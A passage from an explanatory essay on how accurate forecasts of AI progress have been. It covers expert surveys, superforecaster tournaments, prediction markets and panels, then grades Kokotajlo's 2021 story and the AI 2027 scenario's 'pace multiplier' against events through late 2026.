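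Cotra has also changed the milestone she uses for automated research. By August she was forecasting "parity", the point at which the leading company would lose less by firing all its technical staff than by giving up its AI agents. She expects parity at about the same time as the January milestone, but it could be easier to meet. If AI has doubled a company's pace, giving up the agents would cut progress by about half, so the company would reach parity even if firing the staff slowed it by 40%. A 40% slowdown would clearly miss the January milestone, which is the one to use when scoring the 10%.

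## How accurate have experts and forecasting tournaments been on AI milestones?

Ten tasks are too few to judge whether Cotra is a good forecaster, let alone how good forecasters are in general. A much larger record comes from the thousands of AI researchers and several hundred other forecasters who have given dates or probabilities for specific AI milestones since 2016. We can now check many of these forecasts.

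### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. About a fifth of them, 352 people, replied. She asked them when AI would manage each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. The median answer for each task is the year by which a typical respondent thought AI had an even chance of managing it.

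In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the experts' answers in June 2023. He counted six tasks that AI had done before the median date and six that were late, including some that AI still couldn't do. AI wrote a good high-school history essay in 2023, when the experts had expected it. The experts had also given ranges they were 90% sure of. Only one task, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside its range, because AI still had not done it.

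The exact count is doubtful. By the dates in Alexander's table, seven or eight tasks were late, depending on whether half a year matters. The number of early tasks drops from six to four without transcribing accented speech and building a 3D scene from a video, which Alexander lists as done when he grades the 2016 survey but as not done when he grades the next one. He had warned that deciding when AI first achieved something is hard and subjective, and these slips don't affect his main finding that the errors went both ways.

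According to Planned Obsolescence, AI progressed more slowly in games and robotics than the 2016 panel expected, and faster in language and programming.

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and about 740 respondents, nearly all of them new. By June 2023, AI had done nine of the 32 tasks, all before their new median dates. The earliest of those dates was 2024, so no task could have been late yet. The stronger evidence is that the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If the experts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks should ever have come that early.

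AI had arguably done some of the tasks before the survey went out. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. Three judges agreed that this met the milestone "play well enough to win the World Series of Poker", which the 2022 respondents expected in 2027. The respondents also expected AI to sort unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple algorithms in Python in 2025, but Alexander dates both achievements to 2021.

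### Why the 2022 answers were so poor

People who find a finished task on a list of future ones may think they have misread the question. To check whether this explained the forecasting errors, Alexander looked at ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey ended. The judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which respondents had put between four and ten years away. None of the five had been met when respondents answered, so confusion about finished tasks can't fully explain the errors.

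The wording of a question affects the forecast. In 2016, respondents asked for the year when AI would have an even chance of classifying images said 2020, while those asked how likely this was by 2026 said 50%. When Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2061, but when she asked when they could do every occupation, it was 2138. Most people have no settled view on such questions and make up an answer on the spot, so small changes in wording can change it a lot. Analysts add some uncertainty too. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that they have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment.

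**Missing resolution rules** may explain some of the strangest answers. A respondent who pictured a program entering the actual poker tournament could honestly say in 2022 that this had not happened. The rule also mattered for StarCraft. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists a 2018 prediction that DeepMind would have a breakthrough in the game. The report counted it as correct after AlphaStar beat one of the world's strongest players 5–0. The survey's milestone was to beat the *best* players, and Alexander still marked that as not done in 2023.

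**Inattention to news** is also likely, though nobody measured it. A researcher who builds robot arms has no particular reason to follow computer poker.

Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable and give the same number whenever someone asks. The median date moved by three years between the two surveys. If people did only what he suspects, every date would have moved six years later, and if they had real estimates and learned nothing new, the dates would not have moved.

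The dates support Alexander's suspicion. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away. Careful estimates for tasks as different as running a 5K race and writing a pop song would not cluster this way. The 2016 panel may therefore have been partly lucky, because "five to ten years" happened to be about right for language tasks in 2016 and was far too long by 2022. The 2022 respondents were also poor at predicting which tasks would come first, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order.

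The 2016 panel was less lucky with mathematics. It expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and the 2022 panel said 2037. AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, 40 years ahead of the first date and 11 years ahead of the second. In an AI Impacts survey in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the scale of the Millennium problems (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI solved one of the Millennium problems, Navier-Stokes, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

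The 2023 survey was the largest, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* looked for this bias and found that most groups replied at similar rates. If optimists did reply more often, the rest of the field must have been even further off on mathematics.

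### Do practised forecasters do better?

In mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid for a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Superforecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach by June 2022 on several benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong high-school students. Planned Obsolescence gives the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when introduced | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
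|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The score on MMLU rose almost twice as much as forecasters expected, and the score on MATH rose about seven times as much. The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH.

The superforecasters' forecast for MATH was defensible. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would probably need new algorithms. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the superforecasters did, and he thought most of his colleagues expected slower progress still.

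In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following year (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. Two questions prove little, but they show that an expert can correct his forecasts after being badly surprised.

The superforecasters in the next big contest did not correct enough. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened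 in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups predicted slower progress than occurred, but the experts were clearly closer. The likelihood ratios in the experts' favour range from about 2.2 for QuALITY to 3.7 for the Olympiad. Better language models caused all four results, so they aren't independent, and a combined ratio of three or four is easier to defend than the 65 we would get by multiplying the individual ratios.

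The superforecasters and experts in the same tournament overestimated green technology, so they did not underestimate all new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups scored almost the same.

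Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

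Results are mixed on Metaculus, a site where anyone can forecast and build a record. Metaculus analysed its own AI questions and found that its predictions robustly beat naive baselines. Alexander cites a separate analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, which compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based on past frequency. The forecasts beat the formula by 0.88 points on the 56 AI questions and by 1.25 points on all questions. The smaller margin on AI questions could mean AI is harder to forecast, or only that Metaculus asks harder questions about it.

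The site's long-range forecasts were much less steady. For example, users' forecast for when an AI would be able to pass a Turing test, do well on a school exam and play video games started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. It then drifted most of the way back to 2055 for no obvious reason, and fell sharply again in April 2022. Earlier that month, Google had published PaLM, a model that was bigger than GPT-3 and better roughly as known trends implied.

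### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, there was a group of forecasters who expected AI progress to be very fast. The newsletter AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through its readers and posts on X, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

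| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
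| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so some forecasters answered without knowing its scores. The RE-Bench forecast may have matched the result partly by luck, because the result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and nobody had tested two other leading models.

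On Cybench, a hacking test, many respondents did not extend the existing trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because they could bring unwelcome attention. The median forecaster also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and chemical weapons from medium to high, which it did. A question about AI persuasion had no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April.

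Respondents underestimated revenue by a factor of 1.9, their largest error. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for OpenAI, but this explains only a small part of the error. Many said they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from the correct starting total of about $6.4 billion would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years did not expect revenue to grow that fast.

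They were also wrong about the public, who worried about technology much less than they had predicted.

### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month or so. Its forecasts are recent enough to show whether people have learned from the earlier surprises.

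In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted the longest time horizon any model would have by the end of 2026 at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than the usual 50%. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's median forecast.

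Forecasts for mathematics were worse. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines and sits on the panel, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most of the panel. AI had passed 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest readers, who forecast months earlier with less information, were almost exactly right about 2025. Following the benchmarks closely evidently mattered more here than credentials.

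The panel's forecasts about the wider world have a more mixed record. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they reached $100 billion by July. But most panelists correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

The panel's 2025 forecast for the Millennium problems was earlier than the researchers' 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. This forecast hasn't failed, since it allowed for any year up to 2040. But if we spread the 60% evenly over the 15 years, the chance of success in the first year or so was about 6%. The panel's question also counted substantial help, which is one reason its date should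 be earlier than the survey's.

Superforecasters no longer always predict slower AI progress than experts. They expect AI to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2028, two years before the experts do. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes the panel's February median forecasts for when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Superforecasters said 2028, experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

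AI systems have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but not yet beaten them, and superforecasters had warned that even beating them might mean little. The human forecasts date from 2024 and the AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute that runs ForecastBench has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, which gives it a reason to stress such doubts, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat.

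The median expert on the panel gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree AGI exists. If that does happen, the median expert gives a 50% chance that it will have happened by 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% in the late 2050s. They also predict a future vote of the panel, which is not quite the same as predicting AI progress. The institute reworded its account of a result from an earlier wave after readers pointed out this difference, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* describe.

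### Grading your own predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. According to the State of AI Report (2026), 33 of the 69 predictions graded since 2018 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The 2025 predictions did worse than average, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

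These percentages don't measure calibration, because the predictions have no probabilities attached. An excellent forecaster could score 90% with a list of safe predictions or 10% with a list of wild ones. The differences between subjects are a bit more informative. With half credit for partly correct predictions, those about companies and products scored 75% and those about research 63%, but those about geopolitics and investment scored only 38%. The last two groups contain just four predictions each.

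The authors publish a reason for every verdict, and some of the verdicts are generous. In 2021, they predicted that small hybrid models would match the best accuracy on an image test with a tenth of the parameters. They counted this as a hit, citing a model that scored 89.53% against the best model's 90.88%, with about a fifth of the parameters. They also predicted that AI agents would surpass people in large and rich game worlds, and counted a hit for two systems that "make progress in this direction". The authors say they never edit a prediction's wording, but they note under a third hit that the 2024 edition broadened the prediction from acquiring a chip company to acquiring or building one. If we count these three as misses, the hit rate falls to 43%.

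According to the review, most of its misses were wrong about timing more than direction. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It graded this a miss in 2024 but says spending later passed that level, so the prediction was too early by a year or more. In the 2022 tournament, both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million, which was already too low by a factor of at least five.

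One of the paper's nine predictions for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027." This gives no threshold, although the paper says every prediction names an event, a threshold and a deadline.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

Forecasters have mostly expected too little on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue since 2021, but they have often expected too much on robots, games, public opinion, business deals and government action.

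The choice of questions affects this balance. Predictions like those in the State of AI Report mostly say that something will happen within a year. They can fail by being too early, but the list leaves out any advance that its writers didn't think to predict. Benchmarks have the opposite problem, because researchers build them from tasks that AI currently fails but a computer can mark, and companies then train their models to do well on such tasks. A contest about benchmarks therefore tests forecasters on the areas where AI is likely to improve fastest.

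The underestimates may also come from only two or three big mistakes, each of which affected many scores. The surprises on MATH and MMLU in 2022 and the five milestones that ChatGPT met all came from the same advance in language models. Many of the later underestimates followed the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

Todd blames two habits for his forecasts of AI progress being too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in equal steps. A model that goes from 2% to 4% on a hard test has doubled its score, and a similar advance later may take it from 10% to 20% rather than 12%.

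Alexander argued in 2023 against adjusting published forecasts for forecasters' biases, such as by moving them all earlier. He reasoned that the forecasters had already considered their own biases, so a reader who adjusts further is replacing the judgment of hundreds of people with a quick guess. His argument is now weaker for benchmark forecasts, because superforecasters kept underestimating progress after two clear warnings. It still holds for forecasts of jobs, laws or public opinion, where nobody has shown that forecasters consistently expect change to be too slow.

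### Does accuracy on near milestones carry over to distant ones?

The tournament was meant partly to test whether accuracy on short-term questions could help us decide which long-term forecasts to trust. The institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. If the people who did best on questions about 2024 had also shared a view about 2100, we would have had some reason to trust that view.

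A real connection could still exist. Thirty-eight questions measure a forecaster's skill badly, and a noisy measure makes any correlation look smaller:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If skill accounted for a fifth of the variation in scores, and its true correlation with people's views on AI risk were 0.3 (both numbers are invented), the observed correlation would be about 0.13. With 169 participants, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the tournament could have failed to detect the relationship. Also, only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and accuracy on other topics, such as the price of hydrogen, may have little to do with accuracy on AI.

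The 2016 survey shows more directly that accurate forecasts of some AI milestones don't guarantee accurate forecasts of others. By mid-2023, its respondents had done very well on tasks they expected AI to do within about seven years, and their record on history essays and poker was good, but they were wrong by four decades about mathematical proof.

Epoch AI split respondents to the AI Digest survey into those who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 and those who expected this later. The later group's forecasts for 2025 were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

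The groups had similar timelines from the start. Since 90% of all respondents expected such machines by 2040, most of the "long timelines" group expected them in the 2030s. Hardly any respondents thought AGI was 50 years away.

People with short timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people with longer ones. But actual scores were above the median forecast on Cybench and OSWorld and below it on SWE-Bench, so neither group had much of an advantage overall.

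Epoch AI adds that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Someone may expect AI to do very well on every benchmark and still think AGI is decades away, because they believe benchmarks leave out most of what makes a worker useful. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades off. Benchmark results won't settle a disagreement between two such people, because both expected those results.

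Questions about AI's effects should better separate people with short timelines from those with longer ones, but the one clear result so far, on revenue, surprised both groups. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99 / 0.91).

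## How is a whole scenario graded against events?

In surveys and tournaments, forecasters predict benchmarks, revenue and risks one at a time. A scenario joins such predictions into a story in which each event helps cause the next. The story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contains 20 independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all 20 do is about 1% (0.8²⁰). We should still expect about 16 to come true, and readers can later check which ones did.

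Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote one well-known AI scenario and led the writing of another, describes what else a story offers that ordinary forecasts don't in Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He says that writing out every step can reveal a hole in the plot that the author can't fix, or show that a future that sounded crazy consists of sensible steps. It can also raise new questions. For example, he began to wonder what chatbots would say about their own feelings only when his story reached the point where millions of people could ask them.

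### What Kokotajlo expected of 2026

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then assumed it had happened and wrote a history of 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He said he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his story, and that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should produce an equally detailed and more accurate story that they had written in 2021.

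| Prediction | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | The US restricted exports in late 2022 |
| AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as experts | 2025 | An AI did this in late 2022 |
| Companies gain more from letting models work longer than from making them bigger | 2025 | Roughly on time |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | On time |
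| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into separate territories | 2024 to 2026 | Little sign of it |

The Diplomacy prediction is the most instructive. In the story, AI learns to act in the world by playing games, and the technology developed for Diplomacy leads to useful assistants a year later. The Diplomacy milestone came about three years earlier than predicted, but companies built their assistants by training models on mathematics, programming and web research. Kokotajlo correctly predicted useful assistants but not how they would be developed, so anyone who had used the game as an early warning sign would have expected them much too soon.

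He accepts that he basically missed on propaganda, but adds that the effect might be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. That makes this part of the forecast hard to test. But in the story, religious conservatives also build their own email service, social network and payment system, and most people stay within one of four territories of the internet. We would have noticed these changes, so those predictions failed.

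Most of the new chip factories were late, and Collier suggested this shows that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had also predicted there would be no self-driving cars. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so that forecast was, if anything, too cautious. One bad forecast about factories doesn't establish a general rule, and Kokotajlo admits that he gave too few numbers for anyone to measure how wrong it was.

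In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed the two wrong dates and the propaganda as exceptions. This is too generous, and Alexander was Kokotajlo's co-author by then. There is also a selection effect, since the 2021 story became famous partly because it came true, and we don't know how many other forecasts from that year have been forgotten. Still, few people in 2021 were predicting anything like the AI industry of 2026.

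Collier asked Kokotajlo how much this record should make her trust his next scenario. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. The new scenario covered fewer years than the earlier one but reached more advanced technology, and more big changes had to happen as he described for it to be right.

### AI 2027 and the pace multiplier

That next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared on April 3, 2025. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AI models to help build the next. Around the start of 2027, AI takes over the company's programming. By the end of that year, OpenBrain has superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at practically everything. The story has two endings, one in which the race with China continues and one in which the company slows down. The five authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises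 and comments from more than 100 people.

Ten months later, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the story with events. The authors describe their method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete story of how you think the future will go.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the story or going somewhere else entirely. If they are following it, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the story.
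4. Speed up or slow down your view of the rest of the future to match.

The third step produces the pace multiplier, the real speed of progress divided by the scenario's. For a single measure, we can work it out from the time taken to reach the same level:

pace multiplier = months needed in the scenario / months needed in reality

For example, the scenario's leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, more than six months after publication, which gave the prediction a score of 0.44.

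| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Yearly revenue rate of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | A curve from the authors' model | | 1.04, or 0.66 by the curve first published |
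| Uplift in AI software research | A rising estimate | | 0.17 |

The time horizon has two scores because the original graph contained an error. Actual progress was slower than on that graph but slightly faster than on a corrected curve.

The authors concluded that progress across all categories was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They judged that most of their predictions without numbers were on schedule. Some of these were easy. The authors say themselves that the passage on how companies train a model to follow a written list of rules was already true on the day of publication. A harder prediction failed. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real leader was at most two months ahead.

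### From a pace to a date

In the scenario, the takeoff from automated programming to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it takes longer:

21 / 0.65 = 32.3 months

That puts the start of the takeoff in December 2027. In the scenario, the takeoff ends about 33 months after publication, and the same adjustment moves the end to 51 months, or mid-2029. The authors expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years, and after adjusting for this they get mid-2028 to mid-2030.

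In August 2026 they graded the scenario again and, as Todd reports, raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. At that pace, the takeoff would begin between March and October 2027.

These calculations make the strong assumption that the pace stays constant. By the end of 2025, nine months at a pace of 0.65 had covered about six months of the scenario, leaving 15 before the takeoff. The February grade was compatible with progress then moving at the scenario's full speed, which would start the takeoff around the end of March 2027. It was also compatible with progress slowing to 0.3, which would stretch the remaining 15 months to 50 and start the takeoff in early 2030.

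Events in 2026 suggest that the pace did change. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI programming had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, after a year in which the authors had mostly moved their forecasts later.

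Taken at face value, the August grade implies an even bigger change. An overall pace of 0.8 over 16.5 months covers 13.2 months of the story, and events had covered about 5.9 of those by December. The other 7.3 months of story took 7.5 months of real time, so events in 2026 would have moved at almost exactly the scenario's speed. But the authors didn't grade the same predictions both times, which may account for part of the increase.

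### The scenario's markers for the end of 2026

In February, the authors also listed the measures they would watch during 2026 and the level each should reach by December if events followed the scenario.

| Measure | Level for the end of 2026 | Latest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue rate of the leading company | $55 billion | About $65 billion in September | Passed early |
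| Its valuation | $2.5 trillion | About $2.2 trillion in early December | Slightly short |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Three work weeks, or 120 hours | Perhaps eight hours | Far short |
| Uplift in AI software research | 1.9 | Perhaps 2.4, very uncertain | Probably passed |

**Revenue** was well ahead of the scenario, even though many readers had considered the scenario extreme. Todd compares Anthropic's $65 billion in September with the scenario's $38 billion for the same month.

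**The valuation** comes from Anthropic's share price. According to the Associated Press, the first day of trading in November valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, with the shares 17% above their offer price. Fortune reported that they were about 45% above it on December 4, which works out at $2.2 trillion. This marker could easily change from missed to met before the end of the month. (Eli Lifland, one of the authors, has also given the scenario's December figure as $3 trillion, which would be harder to reach.)

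**The time horizon** is the clearest miss. METR's November estimate of about 40 hours is for a 50% success rate. In the spring, METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours for 50% success and about three hours for 80%, a ratio of at least five. At the same ratio, the November horizon for 80% success would be at most eight hours. Even if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will take another 14 months to grow from eight hours to 120.

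Yet in February the time horizon had been almost exactly on pace. Both results can be right because the scenario's curve bends sharply upwards. In mid-April the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and it would have had to double about every six weeks to reach 120 hours by the end of December. A good grade on the flat part of the curve is only weak evidence that the forecast will hold on the steep part, where the scenario's more dramatic claims begin.

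The marker also depends on which model is used. The three weeks come from the authors' original model, but a trajectory they built in their newer model to match the scenario's speed reaches about a year by the same date. If a forecaster can choose between the two figures after publication, there is no single prediction to grade.

**Uplift** depends on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, perhaps 80% of it because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI, presumably from 2^0.8 = 1.74. The 1.7 covers all progress, while the marker covers only software research. If software normally provides half of all progress and AI speeds up only that half, software research must be going about 2.4 times as fast, which beats the marker of 1.9. But if overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast,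 the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.5, which falls short of the marker.

Lifland and colleagues say that the acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, gave a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. They wrote quickly and warned that their modelling may contain errors, but they think errors are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

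Being five months ahead after 19 months means a pace of about 1.3 times the forecast's. In February, uplift had scored 0.17. AI research has accelerated since then, but not plausibly by enough to explain such a large change, so most of it must come from how uplift was measured each time.

### How a revised guess can look like a slowdown

The scenario started from an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. After METR published its 2025 developer trial, the authors decided this estimate had been too high. By February 2026, their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025.

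For example, suppose a forecaster thinks uplift is 1.2 in April and predicts 1.4 by December. Later evidence suggests it was 1.05 in April and 1.25 in December. Uplift rose by 0.2, as predicted, but December's figure is only 0.05 above the published April estimate of 1.2, so the pace multiplier is 0.05 / 0.2, or 0.25.

As the AI Futures Project (2026) explained to a reader, uplift did increase a lot during 2025, and the low score is arguably unfair to the scenario. The score reflects a real delay, since a process that starts further back will finish later, but it expresses that delay as a slow speed. At a pace of 0.17, the 21 months before the takeoff become 124, and the takeoff begins in 2035. If uplift is growing at the predicted speed from a lower starting point, it was about seven and a half months behind at the end of 2025 and will stay that far behind, so the takeoff begins in August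 2027. Reporting the delay and the speed separately would avoid this problem.

### What else the number depends on

The 65% also depends on how the authors averaged. They averaged each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and the authors didn't want it to dominate the result. That is sensible, since most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. But the choice can shift the start of the takeoff by 11 months, from May 2027 at 84% to April 2028 at 58%.

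The August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed makes sense if the aim is to measure the current speed. However, the SWE-bench prediction was among those dropped, and it had one of the worst results in February, so removing it would have raised the average even if nothing else had changed. Grading the old list alongside the new one would have shown how much the removals raised the average.

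The largest error in August was about public opinion. The scenario had predicted that many more people would name AI as an important issue, but the survey the authors had chosen showed no increase. AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. A reader objected that the authors mostly meet people interested in AI, and Lifland agreed that others should trust the chosen survey over the authors' impressions. Someone else gave a better reason for leaving the item out. Public awareness doesn't make AI more capable, so it is weak evidence of when the takeoff will come, and the authors could have excluded it on those grounds before they knew the result.

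The scenario's authors make all these choices, and their reputations are at stake. They publish each prediction and verdict in a spreadsheet, and they don't seem to have graded themselves leniently. *Checking in on AI-2027* (October 2025), whose author has no stated connection with the project, was much more lenient and called the scenario's August predictions late by "weeks, not months".

That verdict rests on a test that the authors scored as one of their worst failures. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of September, three points short of the prediction and a month late. The authors didn't count that score because the model made many attempts at each problem and chose the best one. A commenter who accepted the 82% still found progress a third slower than predicted. The scenario implied a rise of 15 points in five months, or three a month, and the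 real rise was 12 points in six months, or two a month. A delay of a few weeks is large relative to the few months the forecast covered.

OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, changed versions, as METR's tests did later. The scenario predicted a score of 65% on the original version, but by autumn people were using a corrected one. With the change, one model's score rose from 28% to 36% and another's fell from 38% to 31%, so nobody could say exactly what score on the new version would match the predicted 65%.

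### Should a good scenario run late?

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can expect a multiplier below 1. The authors have said that 2027 was their most likely year for the takeoff and that their median dates were later. Readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* pointed out that a story built from the most likely next step will usually run too fast, because a step can finish only a little early but can finish very late.

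A story can look almost twice as fast as reality even if its writer gets every probability right. In a story with five steps, each step might have a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. If the writer always chooses the likelier length, the story takes 15 months, but the chance that events move that fast is only 0.6⁵, or 8%. In the median outcome, two steps are slow and events take 27 months, so they move at 15/27, or 0.56, of the story's pace.

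One of the authors replied that they hadn't followed this rule mechanically. They had balanced what seemed most likely at each point against keeping the whole story plausible, including some surprises. So we can't say how much of the 35% shortfall to expect in advance, but the 65% alone doesn't show that the authors overestimated the speed of AI. A better check is whether events fall within the range of dates they gave at the time.

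### Steve Newman's assessment

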